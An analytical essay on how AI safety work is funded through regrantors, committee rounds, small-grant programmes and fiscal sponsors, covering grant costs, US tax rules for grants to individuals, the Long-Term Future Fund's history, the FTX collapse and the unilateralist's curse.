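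Lightcone Commons has direct grantors, who can fund projects before a funding round and have their budgets refilled by it. Suppose one of them likes the researcher's plan and sends her $10,000. If the round then awards her project the full $34,000, $10,000 of that goes back to the grantor's budget and she receives the other $24,000. If the round awards her nothing, she keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has that much less to give. The platform encourages funders to repay part of the loss when a project narrowly missed being funded, and to give more to grantors whose choices turned out very well.

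Early grantors thus protect applicants against a bad result in the round. But a grantor who wants the money back has to guess what the evaluators will approve, and the safest choice is an applicant the evaluators already know. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, seven recipients had received speculation grants that exceeded the round's final recommendations for them by a total of $590,000. This excess shows that the early grantors weren't just predicting the evaluators' opinions, which would have made them redundant, though a grantmaker could also see it as waste.

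### One person's judgement or a committee's

Regrantors can be very quick, but having a single decision-maker doesn't guarantee speed. The Transformative AI Fund, which has a single head, needs at least six weeks. Manifund's advantage comes from having a dozen or so people with budgets, each handling only a few requests. The S-Process is slower because everyone has to finish together. An applicant who missed Lightcone Commons' August deadline by a day could expect an answer around 23 January 2027, five months later, unless a direct grantor stepped in. Habryka told a critic that later rounds would take about two months on average, and that monthly rounds could cut this to two or three weeks.

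Delegation also makes it easier to fund things most people wouldn't choose. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the software added a thirteenth, simulated evaluator by averaging the opinions of the twelve real ones. It recommended $676,000 for FAR.AI, compared with $243,000 from all the real evaluators together. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, it recommended nothing. The real evaluators recommended $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the three people on a track concerned with protecting human freedom. The simulated evaluator had only a tenth of the round's money, so the institute may have received nothing because the budget ran out, but the difference is still large. A committee that averaged its members' scores would probably have moved money towards projects that everybody quite liked.

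Whether delegating to enthusiastic regrantors is better depends on whether they know something others don't or just have unusual tastes. Manifund's regrantors put $100,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, $10,000 towards a musical about AI safety, and a little over $1,000 towards a pilot experiment on needing less sleep. A committee might have stopped all three. It is too early to tell whether any of them will succeed.

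With a committee, outsiders often can't tell who wanted a grant. Manifund's regrants are public, so if Forethought's work disappoints, anyone can see that Nanda backed it. The public learns less about the S-Process, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports how much came from each group of evaluators but not from each person, and three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 were anonymous. Tallinn sees more than the public does and can stop following an evaluator whose choices disappoint him. Under either system, a person who backs a bad grant can lose only reputation and future influence.

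Delegates can find grantees only among their contacts and people one or two introductions away. Becker funded Lyptus Research in Sydney, far from the field's main centres, but he wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view of the group. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might deal with others they can't communicate with, after several people he trusted had praised the team. Asking trusted colleagues is a sensible way to check a stranger, but it doesn't help people nobody can vouch for. Manifund admits that its 2026 wish list needs more people with unusual networks. The category for them contained one name, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley.

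Open applications make up for some of this. Lightcone Commons imported recent proposals from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a person who had written one application could reach several new funders without reapplying. People who apply to a specialised fund sponsored by the organisation Ought, through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, also enter the standard round. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied.

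Some limits on reach are legal. Habryka had found it very hard to send grants to some countries, including India. An applicant there pointed out that Indian rules on foreign donations exempt payment for services, and suggested research contracts instead. Habryka thought paying for services might be much easier and promised to look into it. In mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons' *Apply* still warned applicants in India that they probably couldn't be paid.

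### What a 2 percent fee rewards

Evaluators at Lightcone Commons receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, on top of the grants. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, whether or not the projects succeed.

She also earns the same whether she fills her budget with two grants of $1 million or with 59 grants of $34,000. If she needs two hours to assess each project, she earns $10,000 an hour on the large grants, which take four hours in total, and about $340 an hour on the small ones, which take 118. The fee therefore rewards evaluators for making a few large grants, which is awkward for a platform whose founder says many of the most effective grants are small.

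Funders decide how much money an evaluator directs, so she can't raise her income just by recommending more grants. They can read her reasons, watch her argue with other evaluators, and move their money elsewhere until the round closes. An evaluator who recommends large grants without much thought should lose funders to someone more careful. Evaluators who avoid discussion can also expect less money. Lightcone Commons charges very large funders lower fees.

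These checks work only as well as funders can judge evaluators. A busy donor who spends ten hours choosing between evaluators will notice a confident writer with interesting opinions more readily than someone who spent a weekend testing an unknown applicant's code. An evaluator also gains by persuading funders that her fortieth choice is nearly as good as her fourth, and by sharing their existing enthusiasms. Mowshowitz worries that directing so much money as an evaluator could distort what people tell him, though he says this hasn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

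A funder who wants small grants could remove the bias by paying evaluators for each small application they assess. At $200 an hour, two hours on each of 59 applications would cost $23,600, less than the $40,000 fee on the same money, though the funder would also have to pay for time spent on rejected applications. Another option is a separate budget for grants below $50,000, so that its evaluator would have no large projects to choose instead.

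### Money for individuals

Lightspeed Grants set out to serve individuals as well as organisations. It accepted requests of $5,000 or more and estimated that applying would take an hour or two. It planned to spend $5 million but recommended $9.62 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, at least three awards went to named researchers: $258,000 to John Wentworth, $230,000 to David Lorell and $202,000 to James Payor. Together they made up 2 percent of the money. All three researchers needed a charity to receive the money for them, and the sums were well above what most small independent grantees ask for. About 77 percent of what the round recommended for them had already been awarded as speculation grants, compared with 21 percent for the round as a whole. Three people are too few to prove much, but they relied far more than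 organisations did on speculation grants, which one person can approve alone.

Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026. By mid-November, its *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the first round's grants were decided and offered a report on them. The award to Manifold Markets doesn't show how individuals did, because Manifold is a company. The useful figures are how many awards of less than $150,000 went to people without an organisation, and how many of those people the evaluators didn't already know. Habryka had said that direct grants would be limited in the first round, so a low count could partly reflect the lack of that faster route. The January round would be a fairer test.

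## What a small grant costs to make

An evaluator at Lightcone Commons who directs $34,000 to the researcher with the lie detector earns $680, which covers only the work of choosing her. Someone also has to confirm her identity, work out whether a charity can lawfully pay her, send the money and read her report. Much of this work takes as long for a $650 grant as for a $150,000 one.

### What goes into one grant

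The first cost is the time applicants spend applying, including those who get nothing, and it doesn't appear in a funder's accounts. The grantmaking.ai round refused 548 of 581 applications. If each had taken a working day to prepare, at the $230 a day used earlier for the researcher's time, the refused applicants put in about $126,000 worth of work competing for $1 million. The true figure may be lower because many applicants reuse old proposals.

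The funder then has to evaluate the applications, and some small ones are hard to judge. In their report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. Linchuan Zhang, the manager responsible, asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the reasoning with a second researcher from outside academia. The applicant originally wanted a full year's stipend but found other money for most of that year while the fund was still deciding.

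The table shows the cost of making a $34,000 grant at a fund that gets 3.3 applications for each one it accepts. The hours are guesses, and staff time costs $75 an hour.

| Task | Time | Who bears the cost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 3.3 applications | 1 day each | Applicants | $760 |
| Evaluating them | 3 hours each | Funder | $740 |
| Legal, tax and identity checks | 3 hours | Funder | $225 |
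| Payment and accounts | 1 hour | Funder | $75 |
| Writing a report | Half a day | Grantee | $115 |
| Reading it | 1 hour | Funder | $75 |
| Total | | | $1,990 |

Based on these guesses, the whole process costs about 6 percent of the grant, and applicants bear nearly half of that. The number of applications affects the cost more than the paperwork does. With the same hour estimates and the 17.6 applications per grant that grantmaking.ai received, the process would cost about $8,500, or 28 percent of that round's average grant.

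A payment abroad can take much longer than the hour in the table. BlueDot Impact reimburses its course participants through the payment services Wise and PayPal, which makes most transfers simple. But a funder may also have to find out whether the recipient's government allows foreign donations, as Habryka was trying to do for India. If it doesn't, the time spent evaluating the proposal is wasted, so it makes sense to ask applicants where they live before reading their proposals.

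### Why it takes more legal work to pay a person than a charity

Many wealthy Americans give through private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. If a foundation gives $34,000 to a public charity, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not require it to supervise the spending. For grants to most other organisations, the foundation must take formal responsibility, which includes sending the IRS detailed reports, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*.

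Grants to individuals come under separate rules, which the IRS explains in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. A private foundation that pays a person for travel, study or similar purposes owes a penalty tax unless the grant meets several conditions. The foundation must choose people on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, under a procedure the IRS approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship, a prize, or money for a purpose such as producing a report or improving a scientific skill. A grant for the researcher's experiment would probably meet this last condition because she plans to publish a report.

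To get its procedure approved, the foundation has to show that it chooses grantees from a broad enough group, using criteria related to the purpose of the grant. The people choosing must not stand to benefit privately from their choice. The foundation must also plan to collect reports and check that grantees did the work. According to the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*, it must keep records of how it evaluated candidates, any disqualifying connection between a grantee and the foundation, and any investigation into a grant that went wrong.

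If a foundation sends the researcher $34,000 without taking any of these steps, the IRS can charge it 20 percent of the grant, or $6,800. A manager who knowingly agreed to the payment without reasonable cause can owe another 5 percent, or $1,700.

Approval costs $3,500 in 2026, according to the accounting firm RSM. The foundation applies online, and the IRS generally handles requests in the order they arrive, as the IRS's *Instructions for Form 8940* (2025) explain. One approval covers all later grants as long as the programme doesn't change materially, but any grant the foundation makes before getting it counts as taxable. A foundation executive quoted in Candid's *The Fine Print* complained that the difficulty lies in defining what a material difference is. (Candid provides information about nonprofits.)

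The fee is a serious cost for a foundation that wants to fund one researcher, since it adds 10 percent to a $34,000 grant. Spread over 100 grants, it comes to $35 each. The foundation also needs lawyers and a record-keeping system, which also cost less per grant in a large programme.

A foundation that hears nothing from the IRS for 45 days may treat its procedures as approved. The IRS ruled in 1981 that if it objects later, the foundation can still pay the remaining instalments of fixed-sum grants it has already awarded without owing the tax, but this protection does not cover renewals. A funder is therefore safer awarding a researcher a fixed sum in instalments than giving her a small grant and renewing it. Prizes can be simpler still. In 1976, the IRS ruled that a foundation could pay an unconditional, unrestricted award to the winner of a competition among craft students without owing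 the tax.

A foundation can avoid most of this by giving to an organisation that chooses the individuals itself. The IRS doesn't treat the money as a grant to an individual if the foundation hasn't earmarked it for a named person and has no agreement that lets it dictate the choice. The foundation may have reason to expect that certain people will benefit, provided that the other organisation really decides. This gives foundations a legal reason to fund intermediaries, besides saving staff time. But the director from the conference can't use an intermediary just to pass $34,000 to the researcher.

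Public charities have more freedom than private foundations to pay individuals. Candid says this about community foundations, but adds that many of the same principles still apply. Public charities must still make sure that their grants serve a charitable purpose. Even a small grant can need a lawyer's attention if the grantee's project might later become a company or the grantee also campaigns for legislation.

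### What fiscal sponsors do

A fiscal sponsor takes over much of this work for the grantee. It receives the donation, checks that the project is charitable, pays the grantee and any contractors, and keeps the accounts. Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, got $121,575 from the Long-Term Future Fund through a sponsor called Ashgro. About $71,000 was his stipend, and most of the rest was for contractors and other expenses. FAR.AI, a research organisation, administered $40,000 for two researchers who were turning blog posts into an academic paper.

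Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the money they handle. If the researcher's sponsor took 5 percent of her $34,000, she would lose $1,700, or about a week and a half of living costs. At 10 percent she would lose nearly three weeks. Either fee is still far cheaper than founding a charity for a six-month experiment. But if the funder can pay her directly, the fee is poor value, because a sponsor that only handles money does nothing to improve the research.

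Sponsors and administrators can also close. The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over. This put the fund under the association of the companies that were already helping to pay for it. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees, all organisations, chosen from more than 100 proposals and given over $5 million between them. A person who depends on one sponsor for her rent has more to fear from a closure than an organisation does, since even a short interruption could leave her without income.

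### How the Long-Term Future Fund outgrew its managers

The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals from 2017, when few other funders did. In 2020 it had about five managers and three application rounds a year. It received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million in total.

Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. Between March 2022 and March 2023 the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The average grant, about $35,000, had hardly changed since 2020, but the fund was making nearly eight times as many grants. It had also become less selective, with 3.3 applications per grant, down from 6.2.

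The fund's managers were still part-time, generally working 3 to 10 hours a week around demanding jobs, and EA Funds as a whole had one full-time employee. The fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023 had six authors, including Bergal and Zhang. If six managers shared the 17 applications that arrived each week, they had between one and three and a half hours for each, including discussion and correspondence. They saved some time by rejecting weak applications early. The reported acceptance rate was 37.4 percent with these early rejections and 50 percent without them, which implies that about a quarter of applications never got a full evaluation.

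The median response took 29 days, but the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days because a few applicants waited much longer. Bergal apologised and accepted much of the blame. She thought rolling applications had made the delays worse, because managers had to track hundreds of separate deadlines instead of setting aside a few busy weeks. New managers kept joining and leaving, and applications took more of Bergal's time when the manager was less experienced. The collapse of FTX at the end of 2022 brought more applications and less money, and kept at least one manager busy with the aftermath.

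The fund also ran short of money. By July 2023 it had just under $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about that much every month. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants it considered good enough to fund. One person who had applied at the end of April said they had emailed twice over four months without a reply. The fund apologised. An applicant who needs to pay rent may be better off with a quick refusal than a decision that takes four months.

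Public reporting was one of the first tasks the fund cut back. Bergal stopped requiring detailed write-ups because managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund relied on a database of grants instead. She hoped that managers would write about grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. She also let grantees keep their grants out of public reports, which she believed brought in better applications. In the 16 months that the 2023 report covers, 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, chose to be left out.

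The fund returned to longer write-ups. Zhang, who joined EA Funds full-time, was the main author of the report on the following 11 months. Thirteen grantees asked to be left out of it, and 25 asked for anonymity. By then Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants, suspecting that some grantees just found it annoying to disclose their funding sources publicly. Bergal still thought dropping detailed reports had been worthwhile because it left more time for making good grants. But donors choosing between funds, and researchers trying to find out what those funds look for, learn little from a database entry.

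### Closure and a full-time successor

EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that it was closing the Long-Term Future Fund and launching a new one (*Transformative AI Fund*, EA Forum, 2026). Caleb Parikh, who led the old fund at the end, said, speaking for himself, that it was less necessary than in 2017 because other funders had set up large programmes for technical research, policy work and career changes. His other reasons were that the fund's managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them and that Habryka had started Lightcone Commons.

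Parikh also said that a full-time team suits small grants, because there are many of them and they need a lot of coordination with the people who handle payments. But the Long-Term Future Fund had deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy work or running organisations, because Parikh doubts that full-time grantmaking leads to the deepest understanding of the field.

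Legal work was a further burden. The fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that would bear the consequences if a grant went wrong. Most grants caused no difficulty, but many of the ones Parikh was most excited about did, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and he ended up considering only grants the charity could comfortably handle. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

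The old managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money. The rest, about $1 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund, which implies a total of around $4 million. The managers planned to distribute their share mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees of 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for evaluators, a saving of about $150,000.

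Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. EA Funds attributes the recent success of its Animal Welfare Fund mainly to appointing a full-time head. When the new fund launched, EA Funds was also hiring a second grantmaker for it and someone to run operations across all its funds. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund is always open to applications, as its predecessor was. Parikh advises the fund, which remains within the same charity. The charity is working on better procedures for the legally awkward grants.

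A full-time team is expensive for a small fund. With $1 million in seed money, Lundin could make about 29 grants of the old average size, as many as the Long-Term Future Fund made in six weeks at its busiest. If two grantmakers cost $250,000 a year, they would use a quarter of the seed money. The same amount is less than 3 percent of the $9.1 million the old fund gave away in 2022–23. A full-time team makes sense only if the new fund raises much more, which it is trying to do.

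At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise response times and warned that they would be longer in the first few months. It said it would publish its first quarterly report, with performance figures, by the end of 2026, and asked people to judge it by those reports. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the fund when it has a track record, probably in early 2027. It says in *Effective Altruism Funds* that the old managers gave a positive signal by handing over $1 million they could have distributed themselves.

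### What a 5 percent fee pays for

A 5 percent fee like Manifund's would raise about $1,730 on the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2022–23, more than the $1,115 the funder spends in the earlier table. But the same fee would raise only $32 on BlueDot Impact's average grant of about $650 across its first 77.

| Programme | Average grant | 5 percent fee | Staff time it buys at $75 an hour |
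|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's first 77 grants | $650 | $32 | 26 minutes |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants by late 2026 | $3,200 | $160 | 2 hours |
| Manifund regrants | $15,400 | $770 | 10 hours |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | $35,000 | $1,730 | 23 hours |

The fee also has to cover the time staff spend on applicants they refuse. The third row is an average of all Manifund's regrants up to July 2026. If BlueDot had carried out every step in the earlier table for each of its first grants, it would have spent almost twice as much on administration as it gave away.

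Lighter checks are also reasonable for small grants because less money is at risk. If one grant in ten is wasted, a perfect check would save an average of $65 on a $650 grant, enough to pay for 52 minutes of staff time. On a $34,000 grant it would save $3,400, enough for about 45 hours. These are upper limits, since no real check catches every bad grant.

BlueDot's early process stayed within limits like these. It only reimbursed costs that staff had approved in writing, so nobody had to recover unspent grants. It also excluded laptops and other equipment that participants could be expected to own. When BlueDot raised the funding limit to $10,000, it added a possible phone call for requests above $5,000. It has since doubled the funding limit again.

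Most of BlueDot's early recipients had taken or taught its courses, so staff could already know something about them. This advantage doesn't appear in BlueDot's grant costs. A fund that takes applications from strangers would have to spend extra time learning about them or accept more mistakes.

Some small rounds save time by limiting what they fund. In *AI Safety Microgrant Round*, Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson (2022) offered $6,000 of their own money in grants of up to $2,000. They chose projects that bring people into the field because they expected most technical research to be much harder to evaluate. They also turned away projects with a significant risk of doing harm. That is sensible for very small grants, because a $650 project that publishes dangerous information can do damage far greater than the size of the grant, and a reviewer may miss the danger in a 26-minute check.

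### Cheaper ways to choose

If the researcher applies to four funds with separate forms, she may spend four days writing. A shared application would save her three of those days, worth $690. The funders save nothing unless they also share what they learn, and each may receive more applications because applying is easier. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well beyond the required hours on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds, but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. A commenter on a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it hadn't given particular applicants more money. The reason matters because a rejection for lack of staff time doesn't show that the work is bad. But if funders share reviews, one mistaken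 review could lead all four to reject an applicant.

Short application forms save applicants time, and can save funders time if the questions are well chosen. Leong and colleagues expected their form to take less than 15 minutes and planned to call only shortlisted applicants. They also wanted their money to make up at least a quarter of a project's funding or make a real difference to it, because they feared they would otherwise get too many requests to add one more person to an existing programme.

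A funder can use a trial grant to get evidence about an applicant and do less reading. One of the three organisers had paid $200 towards half the cost of ten maths lessons, and the student used the results to win a further grant. For larger grants, where an average of 3.3 people compete for each $34,000 award, a funder could give each applicant $500. This would cost $1,650 per award, more than twice the evaluation cost in the table, and making the extra payments would take more work. But the money would also pay for some research.

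Lotteries save the most evaluation time. Staff reject proposals that fall below a minimum standard, then draw the winners at random from the rest. For a fund with 100 applications, spending three hours on each would cost $22,500. Spending half an hour on each to check the minimum standard would cost $3,750, which is $18,750 less.

If a fund makes 30 grants of $34,000, the money it saves by choosing projects by lottery instead of careful reading would pay for about half of another grant, an increase of less than 2 percent. Careful reading is worth its cost if it makes the chosen projects 2 percent better on average than a random draw would. With $650 grants, the same saving would pay for 28 more. If 60 proposals met the standard, the fund could support almost all of them and would hardly need the lottery. So a lottery mainly suits funders who don't trust their own rankings, or who worry about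 favouritism, since a stranger whose proposal meets the standard has the same chance as a reviewer's friend.

A lottery would also give applicants no reason to polish a proposal that already meets the standard. But it wouldn't account for reviewers' enthusiasm, which matters in hits-based giving. The Long-Term Future Fund generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because its managers thought this more likely to find rare successes than requiring consensus. A fund could keep most of its budget for such choices and use a lottery for proposals near the cutoff, which reviewers have the most trouble telling apart.

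Language models reduce the work of writing applications as well as sorting them. For someone who plans to take a $34,000 grant and do little work, spending a day worth $230 on an application pays off if the chance of success is better than about 1 in 150. If a model cuts the writing to an hour, a chance of 1 in 1,200 is enough. Honest people will also apply more often, and models will help some who have good ideas but write poor English. If the number of applications per grant doubles from 3.3 to 6.6, evaluation costs another $740 per grant.

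Fluent writing is therefore weaker evidence of ability, and funders have less reason to ask for several pages of it. They could instead ask for 200 words and a link to code, then talk briefly to the people they shortlist. A researcher who ran an experiment can usually explain what went wrong the first time, which is harder for someone who has only read a model's summary.

Funders can use models to flag proposals that lack a budget, duplicate another proposal, or come from applicants they can't legally pay, and mistakes in these checks are easy to correct. Letting a model rank proposals is riskier, because it may score conventional plans or writing that resembles its own higher, and applicants can tailor their text to it. A fund that tries this should have staff read a random sample of the proposals the model ranks low. If staff would have funded several of them, the time saved doesn't justify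 using the rankings.

### Whether grantmakers are the scarce resource

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. He expects a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year. Julian Hazell, after two and a half years at Coefficient, made a similar case in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026). He estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide, though he spent only 20 minutes on the estimate. He regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

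Both were encouraging readers to apply for such jobs, and several commenters on Muehlhauser's post disagreed. Scott Alexander said he could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators, who sometimes include him, direct millions after a month or two of work. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if that works.

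Muehlhauser answered that an organisation may be seeking other donors, fall below Coefficient's standard for more funding, or be waiting for a review. He also said that responding to applications is the easier part of the job. His team increasingly identifies missing projects, designs organisations to carry them out and looks for founders, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch questioned the numbers, estimating that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 workers. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations, and many of their grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison is with people who could work in the field if they had funding, and that renewals can involve a lot of advice. Abramovitch wasn't convinced,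 and thought a shortage of good projects might be a reason for grantmakers to start some.

One commenter suggested bringing in part-time outside reviewers when applications pile up, as other fields do. Another asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier.

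Parikh doubts that evaluators' hours are the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He puts more weight on the field's ability to notice and act on important things that others have underrated. Extra reviewers wouldn't help much if they all missed the same thing. But his fund's history shows that evaluators' hours do limit small grants, and he agrees that these grants benefit from dedicated staff. A fund could measure how much this limit matters by giving a random sample of its rejected proposals a second, longer look and counting how many decisions change.

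Hiring more staff at Coefficient might not help people like the researcher much. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly so that staff could spend more time finding founders. If a new grantmaker distributes $30 million a year, works 1,800 hours, and divides that time in proportion to the money, a $34,000 request gets about two hours, while the funder's tasks in the earlier table take about fifteen.

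## How funding for many small grantees goes wrong

A funder can spend the full fifteen hours evaluating the researcher's proposal, make the right decision, and then collapse before paying her. When one large donor collapsed in November 2022, some grantees were left without money they had been promised, and others faced demands to return money they had already spent.

### The Future Fund and its grantees

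The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). It recruited regrantors to recommend grants so that it could quickly fund people its staff had never met. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 regrantors, typically with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. Staff screened their recommendations mainly for conflicts of interest, possible harm and fit with the fund's charitable purpose.

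By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors, and staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours. By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, including 110 of less than $50,000. Few programmes have funded so many small projects so quickly, but nearly all the money came from one man's business.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and said it would probably be unable to honour its commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. He told Howcroft that "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he left and asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year.

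Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. A bankruptcy estate, which gathers a failed company's assets to repay its creditors, can try to recover the company's donations. Howcroft reported that payments made in the 90 days before the filing were at risk, so if Kettnaker had been paid at the start of term, the estate might have tried to recover that money. The estate also pursued older payments.

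Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that its two charities had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX in 2022. At the time, the charities housed the Long-Term Future Fund and other projects. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds.

Lightcone Infrastructure had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it by the time FTX failed. Habryka says he offered the FTX estate about $700,000, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and then sued. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, who all told him not to answer the estate's letters yet. He later thought this advice was a mistake. When a commenter asked why Lightcone hadn't returned money that might have come from fraud, Habryka replied that hardly any was left. Another commenter pointed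 out that Lightcone's work had got some value from the donations, while FTX's victims had got none. That is a strong reason for courts to let estates recover donations, even though it is very hard on a charity that spent the money honestly.

Most small grantees avoided having to repay their FTX grants in the end. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court-appointed examiner's findings from 2024. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. They started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered. But the post adds that many people with grants below $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment. Molly White reports in her newsletter that the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits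 within a few days in November 2024, some of them against nonprofits. The deadline for US claims passed that month.

An intermediary with reserves can protect the people it funds. GiveWell, which directs donations to charities it has evaluated, had granted $1.5 million of FTX money that it received through another fund. GiveWell and the other fund each agreed to repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its own unrestricted money, and FTX's estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the grants. A small fund could keep a reserve for the same purpose, but it would have less money to grant.

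A funder can protect grantees from broken promises by promising only money it already holds. If it pays 30 researchers $10,000 each and owes each another $20,000, it has to keep $600,000 in the bank until the later payments are due. Paying in stages limits how much a funder loses to idle grantees, but it also means honest grantees stand to lose more if the funder fails.

### Many funds with the same donors

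After the collapse, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by ...* invited affected grantees to apply for help, including people expecting money that a Future Fund grantee had planned to regrant. But Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said it was also raising its standard for grants because there was less money in total, so grantees who had lost one large donor faced a more selective one.

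The number of small programmes in late 2026 makes the field's funding look more secure than it is, because several of them depend on the same few donors. Coefficient is a large donor to BlueDot, and online estimates made after FTX's collapse put its share of the Long-Term Future Fund's money between about 40 percent and two-thirds. Jaan Tallinn, whose money also supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz together tentatively pledged about a third of what Lightcone Commons expected to distribute in its first round. When Lightcone needed money for a settlement with FTX, it asked its two biggest funders, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The first declined, and the second gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed.

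Small funds go to the same large donors because one donor with a billion dollars can support a dozen of them, whereas raising $1 million in gifts of $1,000 means persuading a thousand people. These donors also already understand the work.

Suppose five funds each have a 1 in 10 chance of losing their money in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If they lose their money only when a shared donor withdraws, it is 1 in 10. An applicant still benefits from having five funds judge her proposal separately, even though their money comes from one source.

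Capping any donor's share at a third of the budget would force a fund with $600,000 from one donor and $200,000 from everyone else to turn down $500,000, which would hurt its applicants more than the risk of losing that donor does. Asking the large donor for a year's notice before leaving is more realistic, though it somewhat limits the donor's freedom to move money elsewhere and wouldn't have helped when FTX collapsed.

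New donors from AI companies may help less than you would expect from how many there are. If most of their wealth is in shares of a few companies, a fall in those shares could make many of them stop giving at the same time.

### One approval out of twenty

Even when the money is secure, spreading decisions among many people makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project. Suppose someone wants $30,000 to publish a tool that removes safety training from freely downloadable models. He sincerely believes it will help researchers, but it would do more harm than good. Twenty regrantors review the proposal independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one funds it is 64 percent.

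*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and worked out the general case. Each person's estimate of a project's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If each person has probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors follow a bell curve, p is 5 percent when the harm is about 1.6 times the size of a typical error, and 16 percent when the harm is only as large as a typical error. At 16 percent, four people are enough for an even chance that somebody goes ahead. Nobody in the model is careless or selfish, but the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person's estimate is above zero.

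The 64 percent figure depends on all 20 regrantors seeing the proposal, on their errors being independent, and on one approval being enough for the project to go ahead. If the applicant reaches only five of them, the chance falls to 23 percent. With 100 regrantors, it would be over 99 percent. The Future Fund had more than 100 but kept their names secret. This made it harder for applicants to try one after another, but also harder for honest applicants who didn't know a regrantor to find one.

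If the regrantors all rely on the same expert, their errors are no longer independent. In the extreme case they all approve or refuse together, and the chance of a harmful grant falls back to 5 percent, but none of them will fund a good project the expert dislikes. Pooling what each regrantor has found out separately works better because their individual errors tend to cancel out. A regrantor who learns that 19 others refused a proposal should ask what they noticed. But sharing information takes time, people can still disagree afterwards, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the information itself may sometimes be dangerous.

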